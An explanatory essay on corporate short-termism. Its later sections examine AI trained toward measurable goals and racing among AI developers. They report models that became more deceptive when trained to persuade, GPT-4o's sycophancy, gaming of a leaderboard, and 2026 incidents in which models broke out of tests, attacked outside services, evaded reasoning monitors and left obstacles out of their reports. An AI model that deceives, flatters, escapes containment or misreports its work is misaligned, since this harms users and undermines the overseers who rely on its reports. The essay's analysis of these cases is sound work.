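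McKinsey classed 27% of the companies it studied as long-term. Between 2001 and 2014, their revenue grew 47% more than the others' did. McKinsey calculated that if all companies had done as well, the American economy would have had more than five million extra jobs.

The economist Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, takes the worry seriously, partly because short-termism would help to explain weak investment across the economy. But in *Case Still Out on Whether Corporate Short-Termism Is a Problem* (2017), he thinks that the index may simply pick out good companies with good prospects. A firm in a growing market could be right to spend twice its depreciation on new machines, and a firm in a shrinking market could be right to replace only half its old ones. The index would favour the first firm, whose revenue would then grow faster.

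The margin indicator makes this problem worse, because it contains revenue growth, one of the results McKinsey reported. If two companies both increase their profits by 8%, but one increases its revenue by 10% and the other by 5%, the first looks more long-term. McKinsey therefore found faster revenue growth among long-term companies partly because of how it defined them.

Three of the indicators mainly concern how companies manage their reported figures. A company that narrowly beats its forecast by changing an accounting estimate may not have given up any investment. The estimate of five million jobs has a further weakness because the successful companies gained some of their growth by taking customers from others, which not every company can do.

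Surveys of executives may partly reflect self-interest. In a 2013 survey of more than 1,000 directors and senior executives by McKinsey and Canada's national pension fund, 79% felt especially pressured to show strong results within two years, and 86% thought that a longer horizon would improve performance. Roe accepts that many executives sincerely believe this, but they would also benefit from less pressure to perform. In the same survey, 46% of respondents said the pressure came from their own boards, although some directors said they were passing on demands from investors.

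### Share prices after a research cut

If investors reward short-termism, a company's share price should hold up when it cuts research to improve its earnings. Tong and Zhang tested this with American companies whose earnings before tax and research costs had fallen from the previous year, but by little enough that cutting the research budget by up to 20% would have made up the difference. For example, if these earnings fell from $120 million to $114 million and the company had spent $50 million on research, it could avoid reporting a decline by cutting research by $6 million.

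One study compared 825 cases in which a company cut research and matched the previous year's earnings with 1,753 in which a company didn't cut research and reported lower earnings. On average, the companies that cut research beat analysts' latest forecasts by about 11 cents a share, while the others missed by about 8 cents. Yet over the five days around the earnings announcement, the companies that cut research had stock returns about 1 percentage point lower. After adjusting for the earnings surprise, company size and other news, the difference was 1.4 to 1.7 points. For a company worth $200 million, roughly the median among those that made cuts, that is around $3 million.

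Investors could see the cuts, because nearly all the companies published their research spending on the same day as their earnings. The penalty appeared only at companies with more sophisticated investors. Tong and Zhang measured sophistication by the share of stock held by institutions that don't just track an index. The penalty was smaller at companies that had probably been investing too much.

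These results are evidence against the idea that investors are easily fooled. However, a research cut can also reflect bad news. If a drug fails in trials, a company may rightly spend less on it, and its share price should fall because of the failure. Tong and Zhang can't fully separate such a fall from a penalty for short-termism.

An earlier study by Sanjeev Bhojraj and colleagues (2009) found different timing. Share prices initially rose when companies beat forecasts while cutting research or advertising and using favourable accounting estimates, and investors punished the companies only later. Tong and Zhang object that the study counted any change in research spending below that year's median as a possible cut. If the median company increased its research spending by 10%, a company that increased it by 8% would look short-termist.

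Even if Tong and Zhang are right about investors, managers still made the cuts. Chief executives who cut research received larger bonuses and higher total pay than those who didn't. This fits Jensen's original view that short-termism comes from paying managers according to accounting profit. A sceptic can therefore use this study to defend the stock market, but not to show that companies aren't short-sighted.

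### What the totals leave out

Critics can reply that total research spending doesn't show which projects companies dropped. An industry that spends $3 billion more on minor product updates and $1 billion less on basic research would report a $2 billion increase. Roe answers that when one firm neglects a good project, a private company, a venture capital fund or another listed firm can pursue it and profit. Fried and Wang give the example of fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas that small, privately backed firms developed before the oil giants did. But others can pursue only the opportunities they can see and use, and no rival can train a company's staff or repair its relationship with its customers.

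A second reply is that profits can stay high while the company harms people outside it. Roe considers this a separate problem from short-termism. A factory that pollutes a river for 50 years may be an excellent long-term investment for its owners, and making them more patient wouldn't clean the river. *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (Roe, 2022) argues that longer horizons would do little or nothing about climate change, which needs rules that make companies pay for the harm they cause. The distinction is less clear for research, since cutting it to meet an earnings target may deprive other firms of discoveries they could have built on. Governments could still address that loss by subsidising research, without trying to change managers' horizons.

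Hidden investments, such as staff training and customer service, are the hardest problem for the sceptics, because a company's accounts don't show when it cuts them. Sceptics can answer that neglecting them for decades should eventually have lowered profits, and that a theory no data could contradict has little value. The first point limits how large the loss can be but, as the earlier calculation shows, doesn't rule out a moderate one. The second is fair against vague claims about the whole economy, but less fair against studies of single companies, such as the one in which Larkin estimated that a software seller lost 6 to 8% of its revenue through unnecessary discounts.

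### Disputes about size and disputes about existence

Hardly anyone disputes that some managers sacrifice long-run value. Fried and Wang write that public companies probably have some short-termism, and Roe concedes that share prices sometimes overreact to a few cents of profit. According to Oxford Law Blogs, Roe finds that company-level studies are split about evenly on whether short-termism is a serious problem, though he is more convinced by the studies that find it is not.

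The size of the loss matters because the usual remedy, protecting managers from shareholders, has a cost of its own. If short-termism lowers a company's value by 1%, and protected managers would waste 3% of it on unprofitable expansion, protection makes the owners poorer. It would make them richer if the percentages were reversed.

Other disputes are about whether a problem exists at all. Kaplan sees no sign that investors as a group undervalue distant profits, while Sampson and Shi think they increasingly do. Economists also disagree about whether pressure to meet targets makes owners poorer on balance. In Terry's model it makes them slightly richer, because it stops managers from spending too much on research. Economy-wide investment totals can't settle that question, because they fall whether companies give up good projects or bad ones.

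## What happens when companies aim AI at measurable results

Companies now use AI to write advertisements, answer complaints and produce software, and they can train or select it to raise whatever they measure. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning will help us get what we can measure more than it helps us get what we want, because a computer can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that raise the measured result. For example, it is easier to check whether an argument persuaded someone than whether it helped them find the truth, and easier to count reported crimes than the crimes police prevented. He thought people could correct the worst problems for a while by choosing better measures, but that this would get harder as the systems became more complex.

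An obvious objection to this hypothesis is that firms and governments have always relied on imperfect measures and have often replaced the ones that did too much damage. Researchers can test the first part of the argument by training an AI to raise one measured result and looking for harm that the measure leaves out. Whether companies would notice and correct such harm is harder to study in a laboratory, so the best evidence comes from real products.

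### Training AI to win customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to sell products, win votes and attract readers on social media. In the sales task, a model read the description of an electronics product and wrote two pitches for it. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers, who each commented on the pitches and chose one. The other two tasks worked the same way, with candidates' biographies and news articles in place of product descriptions. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

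El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before that pitch. In what they call text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each customer would say about the two pitches. They applied both methods to two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and told the models to stay truthful.

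Deception was measured by having a larger model, GPT-4o, compare each message with its source and flag any misrepresentation. People checked a sample of 20 pitches and found 10 misleading. GPT-4o had flagged eight of those and none of the others.

The results for the models trained with text feedback were:

| Task and model | Choices won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
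|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The training made the models more popular in every case and less truthful in all but one. In the election task, the models also used more populist language. El and Zou count this as a harm, although a populist statement can be true.

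### Three more misleading pitches in a thousand

The study's best-known claim, that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, combines figures from two different versions of Llama. The version trained by rejection fine-tuning won 56.3% of choices, 6.3 points more than an even split, and its misleading pitches rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from the version trained with text feedback. "Sales" also overstates the first figure, because customers had to choose one of two pitches and couldn't decline to buy.

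The 14.0% rise is also small in absolute terms, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times. In two runs it flagged 26 from the untrained model and 26 from the trained one, so the whole increase comes from the other run, in which it flagged 18 and 28. The result for Qwen's social media posts is much more reliable. The number containing false information rose from about 17 to 49, and the counts hardly varied between runs. But Llama's false posts fell from about 80 to 57 even as it won more readers, so training for popularity doesn't always make a model less truthful.

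It is also uncertain how well the simulated audience represents real people. One of the example customers is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced these characters with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town, misleading sales pitches still increased by 18% on average. But false statements in the election task no longer increased on average, and messages that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

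In El and Zou's study, real people comparing pairs of product descriptions chose the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. Deception can explain little of this preference. Even if customers had unanimously chosen every pitch that GPT-4o flagged as misleading, those pitches would have added only about 1.3 points to the model's share. Unless GPT-4o missed many misleading pitches, most of the gain came from something else, such as livelier writing. A company could therefore have discarded the flagged pitches and kept nearly all the benefit.

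El and Zou describe the harm as a product of market competition. But both pitches in each training comparison came from the same model, so a monopolist could train its sales staff's AI the same way. The simulation also leaves out a consequence that matters in real markets, since its customers never discover that a phone case isn't silicone and come back to complain. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace with something like this consequence. AI merchants revise their product listings over several rounds to maximize long-run sales, which depend partly on a star rating. There, a false claim pays only if the sales it wins now are worth more than the sales a lower rating loses later.

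### Inventing evidence to persuade a juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in a related experiment, reported in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used records of 1,221 historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model, playing the prosecutor, had three turns to persuade another model, playing a juror, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so invented evidence was easier to identify than exaggeration in a sales pitch.

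Wei and colleagues rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for raising the juror's estimated probability of guilt. With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, the smaller of their two main models raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after 100 steps of training. Meanwhile, its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more claims when they tried to sell a house or give advice on nutrition, although they hadn't trained on either task.

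Honest methods worked too. Logical argument, for instance, was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. But the reward was the same whether the prosecutor used logic or made something up, so training reinforced both. This is Holmström and Milgrom's problem again, with honesty as the unmeasured task. Telling the models which methods were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. A model would correctly identify the forbidden methods in its written reasoning, then use them in its speech to the juror.

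Wei and colleagues got better results by subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each unacceptable method the prosecutor used. A false claim that raised the juror's estimate by 20 points would then gain 0.2 and lose 0.3, for a net loss. After this training, the smaller model used 57% fewer unacceptable methods, but its persuasiveness improved by only 27%, compared with roughly 75% under the original reward. When the researchers first trained it on examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model, it used 72% fewer unacceptable methods and its persuasiveness improved by 31%. Honesty therefore reduced the measured result much more here than it seems to have in the sales task, and a company would have to accept that loss to get it.

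The experiment had no defence lawyer, and the model that played the juror also judged which of the prosecutor's methods were unacceptable. Real customers, by contrast, can read reviews and ask a rival about the product. Other evidence is mixed. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports strategic deception by AI bargaining agents in simulations. But *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that 50 steps of training towards business goals raised a model's rate of deception by only two percentage points, an increase that wasn't statistically clear.

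### Four days of flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it trains its models by scoring their answers with several reward signals, including accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

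Before the release, several expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the basis of these results, and later said this was the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have settled the testers' doubts, because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal, so a flattering model would do well on both.

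The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to hold back a release over testers' doubts, even if the measured results were good.

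This supports the first part of Christiano's argument, though less cleanly than an experiment would, because OpenAI changed several things at once and is describing its own mistake. The quick withdrawal counts against the idea that companies won't notice when a measure goes wrong. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and the flattery was obvious enough for many of them to complain. If the model had become only slightly more agreeable with each update, people might have taken much longer to notice.

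### Five per cent more daily users

OpenAI continued to care about how often people came back. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries from November 2025, describes a company under enormous pressure to justify its valuation and attract the billions of dollars it needs for chips, staff and data centres. According to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" in October and told employees that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

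The number of daily users is a reasonable proxy for usefulness, since people tend to stop using a product that doesn't help them. But the number can also rise without the product becoming more useful. Someone who gets a complete answer on Monday and returns with a new question on Friday counts as a user on two days that week. If the chatbot had encouraged them to keep discussing the first question, they might have counted on five days. These reports don't establish that OpenAI made ChatGPT worse to reach the goal, but they do suggest that the company was judging a safety improvement partly by its effect on user numbers, only six months after it had withdrawn a model whose appeal to users was a problem.

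In December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he told staff to delay other work, including advertising. Newsday reports that he wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable and more personalized. Advertising would probably have brought in money sooner, so a company that cared only about the next few quarters' revenue might have put it first. The delay could reflect patience, but it could also reflect a wish to protect the user numbers that investors were watching.

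### The best of 27 scores

AI developers also compete for places on public rankings. The best known in 2025 was Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two unnamed models and voted for the better answer. A model's score depended on how often it won and against which models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

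Private testing can inflate a score even if nobody designs a model to please the voters. Suppose a company tests several versions that are all equally good, with a true score of 1,300, and that chance moves each measured score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). If the company publishes the highest, its average published score will be:

| Versions tested | Average published score |
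|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 1,306 |
| 10 | 1,315 |
| 27 | 1,320 |

On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, so the company's model would appear to beat an identical one from a rival that tested only one version. Collecting four times as many votes for each version would halve both the error and the exaggeration.

If the versions do differ in quality, testing many of them also helps find a good one. Suppose their true scores vary by about 10 points as well. The best of 27 would then score about 28 points above the average version, and about half of that lead would reflect real quality. The Arena's operators defended private testing, saying that any developer could submit more models. But a small laboratory may not have 27 versions to submit.

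Besides luck, Llama 4's Arena ranking depended on a version of the model that the public could not download. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Maverick model had come second, but it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the Arena tested the public version, it came 32nd. Meta had used the Arena's votes much as OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings, and in this case outsiders could correct the score because they had the released model.

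### Code that is quick to write

When companies measure the benefits of AI in software development, the easiest thing to count is how much code people write. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools had raised coding activity far more than they had raised releases of finished software. The extra code may still be useful, since some of it may appear in later releases after people have reviewed and tested it. But a manager who measured only activity would greatly overstate how much more software customers were getting.

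Extra code can also slow later work. Hao He and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that hadn't. Development sped up a great deal, but only temporarily. The code also became more complex and produced more warnings in automatic quality checks, and these changes lasted. The researchers estimate that the added complexity and warnings were a major reason development slowed again.

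Suppose a team has 1,000 hours a month and spends 800 writing new code and 200 fixing old code. An AI tool doubles the amount of new code the team writes per hour, but that code is harder to maintain, so the time needed for fixes grows by 50 hours every month. After eight months, the team spends 600 hours on fixes and has 400 left for new code, so it writes only as much as it did before it had the tool. A manager judged on the first six months would look successful. This resembles Stein's model, in which a manager borrows from next year's earnings at a cost that investors can't see.

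The projects in that study had chosen to use the tool, and nobody had set them a target. An output target could make matters worse, since programmers would have less reason to spend time simplifying their code. Newer tools may also write better code or help to repair it, in which case maintenance costs would grow more slowly.

Some companies measure the use of AI itself. In April 2025, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees that performance reviews would include questions about their use of AI. Use is an even weaker proxy for value than code is, because someone can raise it by asking a chatbot questions to which they already know the answers. Such a target may still make sense in the short run. Learning a new tool takes time and makes people slower at first, so employees who are busy with this month's deadlines may put it off even when it would be worth the effort. A target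 for AI use might encourage them to take a longer view. It becomes harder to justify once they know how to use the tool and can judge for themselves when it helps.

### Measures that served the long run

In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. It said the assistant was doing the work of 700 people, had cut average resolution time from 11 minutes to under two, and got the same satisfaction ratings as human staff. But in May 2025, more than a year later, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and the quality of service had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again. Either service got worse after the first month or the satisfaction ratings didn't reflect the problem.

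Customer service also provides one of the best examples of measured and unmeasured results improving together. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. On average, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour. Customers also became more polite and asked to speak to a manager less often, which suggests that agents weren't merely ending conversations sooner. The gains went mainly to less experienced agents. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little, so even in this case an average could have hidden some harm.

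The software company's assistant was trained on conversations handled by the company's most successful agents, so it passed on skills that newer staff would otherwise have taken months to develop. Klarna's assistant instead replaced people in many conversations. This contrast may explain part of the difference in quality, though two companies are too few to be sure.

A company can also look for a better measure. Google can raise its revenue this week by showing more advertisements next to its search results, but people may learn to ignore them. *Focusing on the Long-Term* (2015), by Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, describes how the company measured this learning. Google showed two groups of users different amounts or kinds of advertising for several weeks, then showed both groups the same advertisements and compared how often they clicked. Any remaining difference came from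 what users had learned earlier.

Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 5% at first, but users gradually become 8% less likely to click. Revenue ends up about 3% lower than at the start (1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966), yet an ordinary one-week test would show a gain. Google's researchers found that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen before, and they built a model that predicted the long-run effect of a change from the results of a short test. Google then halved the advertising on its mobile search pages.

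The method worked because the same people kept coming back to Google, and annoying them eventually reduced Google's own revenue. It would be much less useful to a company that sells each customer one phone case, or to one whose chatbot harms people who happily keep using it.

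## Whether rivalry between AI developers shortens their horizons

Google could afford to show fewer advertisements because it expected the same people to keep searching for years. An AI developer may feel unable to wait if it believes the first company to build a powerful enough system will win most of the future profits. It may then cut safety testing even if its owners are patient. Shorter tests and weaker promises suggest this has happened, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also paused work, held back models and asked for laws that would slow both them and their rivals.

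### A race that rewards taking risks

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of a race between AI developers. Each team has a capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level, and otherwise works. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk.

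A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works, 1 − e if a rival's system works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, so at e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.50. But if one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its payoff to 0.54, while its rival's payoff falls to 0.41. The rival then has a reason to cut its own precautions. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where each expects 0.25, because a team that went down to 0.4 would get 0.24. Each team's expected payoff is then half of what it was under complete safety, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

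With n teams, lowering safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains xse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added x to the risk of disaster, which costs it x/n. The gain equals the cost when

s = μ/(en)

or s = 1 if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous, while a high μ makes it safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. With μ still at 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

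| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information about capabilities increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to hurry. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. If skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and in a race of five teams, all five are unlikely to be weak.

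Companies could reduce enmity by promising to share very large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies this idea with the same model. In the two-team example, lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 raises each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.75, because losing is less bad and neither team cuts its precautions any more.

### When rivals have a reason to hold back

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once and can't react to the others. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain a lot when all are careful and lose a lot when none are. It also helps if a developer gains little by cutting corners while others are careful, and loses little by being careful while others cut corners.

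For example, suppose a developer gets 10 if both companies test carefully, 9 if only it cuts testing, 4 if both cut testing, and 2 if only its rival cuts testing. It should test carefully if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If it got 3 instead of 2 for being the only careful company, a chance above one-half would be enough. But if it got 11 instead of 9 for being the only one to cut testing, it would do so however much it trusted its rival.

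In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

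Suppose two firms can each advance capability by one unit a year at full speed, and safety research advances half as fast. Each unit of progress raises a firm's own profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Profits then grow by about 10% a year if both firms race and 5% if both slow to the speed of safety research. If the risk from getting ahead of safety research is below 5% a year, the extra growth outweighs it, so the firms race. If the risk is above 10%, the firms can sustain the slower pace but not endless racing.

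Between 5% and 10%, either outcome is possible, depending on what the firms expect of each other. At 7%, both firms would do better if they both paced themselves. But a leader that expects its rival to race regardless would lose about 10 points of growth by slowing down, so it races too.

Pacing is harder if firms can hide their progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with a discount rate of 15% and a 7% risk, pacing breaks down if a firm can develop a system in secret for more than about 4.7 years before releasing it. At a risk of 5.5%, the limit is about one year. Knowledge of rivals helps in this model because a firm can respond to cheating, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can only use it to decide how much risk to take.

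The firms in this example count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so they would race at a 4% yearly risk even if the disaster also threatened millions of other people. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they cared about that wider harm.

Other recent work is more pessimistic. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The prospect of disaster can deter a company only if its own restraint would make the disaster less likely, and a company that thinks its rival will cause the disaster anyway has little to gain from holding back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that speed itself reduces safety. If racing halves the time before stronger systems arrive, researchers have half as long to learn how to control the current ones, even if no developer skips a test.

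### Fast rivals and impatient investors

A race differs from a quarterly target because, in a race, the careful choice may not be worth more even in the long run. Suppose three more months of testing would remove a 10% risk of a failure that would cost a company $20 billion, and the delay would cost $0.5 billion in sales. The tests have an expected value of $2 billion, so a patient owner would accept the delay. If the delay also lowers the company's chance of winning a $100 billion prize by five percentage points, it has a further expected cost of $5 billion, and the same owner would release the system now.

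A company that releases early because it expects a lasting advantage from getting ahead isn't being short-termist, even if it is wrong about the advantage. The early release may still be very bad for everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken each other, which suggests that no lead has been decisive so far. Those who believe in a lasting advantage reply that this could change once AI can do most AI research, because a small lead might then grow quickly.

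Even without a race, both companies would face pressure from investors because they have to keep raising money. The two pressures also have different remedies. Patient shareholders or a foundation could protect a company from investors, but they can't stop a rival from winning the race. An agreement between rivals would ease the pressure to race, but it wouldn't help a company that is running out of money.

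Neither growth nor a top ranking measures harm that appears later or falls on outsiders. Some of this harm occurs even before a model is released. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services.

### Shorter tests and a conditional promise

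In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them said they had found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That could explain part of the change, but automated tests mostly check for problems that someone has already thought of.

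The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for handling dangerous abilities in AI models. The new version allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

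Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert*, links another release to a rival. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, the same month that Altman declared a "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3. The timing shows that OpenAI responds quickly to rivals, but not that it tested GPT-5.2 less.

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It dropped that promise in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems.

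This is some of the clearest evidence of pressure from rivals, as opposed to investors, because Anthropic cited rivals as the reason. The new promise also resembles the behavior of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who takes precautions only in proportion to its lead. Such a promise is weakest when the race is closest. But the old promise may not have been worth much more if Anthropic would have broken it when a rival came close.

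### What made the companies stop

Over the following months both companies nevertheless slowed down several times:

| Step | How long it lasted | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training of models meant for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI delays parts of its work on Astra | From early August to about 1 September | Its own tests of the model's hacking ability |
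| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Several weeks | Break-ins by its models during tests |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Until 1 October | A research model's access to the internet |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Until a replacement on 17 November | Poor results in safety tests |
| Anthropic delays its next large training run | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Dario Amodei |

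Three of the six steps followed incidents, and two followed the companies' own tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and the first evidence about Astra as reasons for the company's August measures. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, on the latest models meant for release. Smaller training runs and work on products continued.

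OpenAI's own framework, not a regulator, required the company to slow down its work on Astra, and a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The case shows that a rule a company wrote in advance can restrain it. But OpenAI could have changed the rule, and by 18 August it was rewriting the framework for other reasons.

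Employees may have mattered more than governments. In July, 1,171 people at the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said every company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, were among them. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research, but they didn't ask for an immediate pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it hadn't paused (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

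Anthropic initially took a different position, saying on 14 August that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. On 31 August it disclosed that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations involving outside systems and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The two statements don't directly conflict, since pausing some training environments isn't the same as pausing a whole model.

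OpenAI's second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, while earlier press reports gave 20 September, so it is unclear how quickly the company reacted. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported further flaws, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

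### Whether the shelved model's replacement was safer

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of its restraint, because it gave up a release that customers would have seen. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called off the October launch after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised limits or at telling users what work it had done.

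GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. These results don't show that the extra weeks solved the problem, though the new model may still be much better than GPT-6.1.

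The earlier delay to Astra was followed by better results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes simulated tests, run without the usual safeguards, in which models had a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere.

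### What the pauses cost and who gained

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it covers, so a company that spends $100 million running monitored models would pay about $20 million more. This cost continues for as long as the monitoring does, unlike the cost of a two-week pause.

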